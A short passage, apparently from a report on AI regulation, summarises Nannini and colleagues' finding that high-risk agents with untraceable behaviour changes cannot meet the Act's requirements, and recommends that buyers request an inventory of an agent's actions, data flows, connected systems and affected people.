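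Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The company can ask for that inventory when it buys an agent, without waiting for the legal deadlines, and use it to decide which hosts and files its channels must cover.
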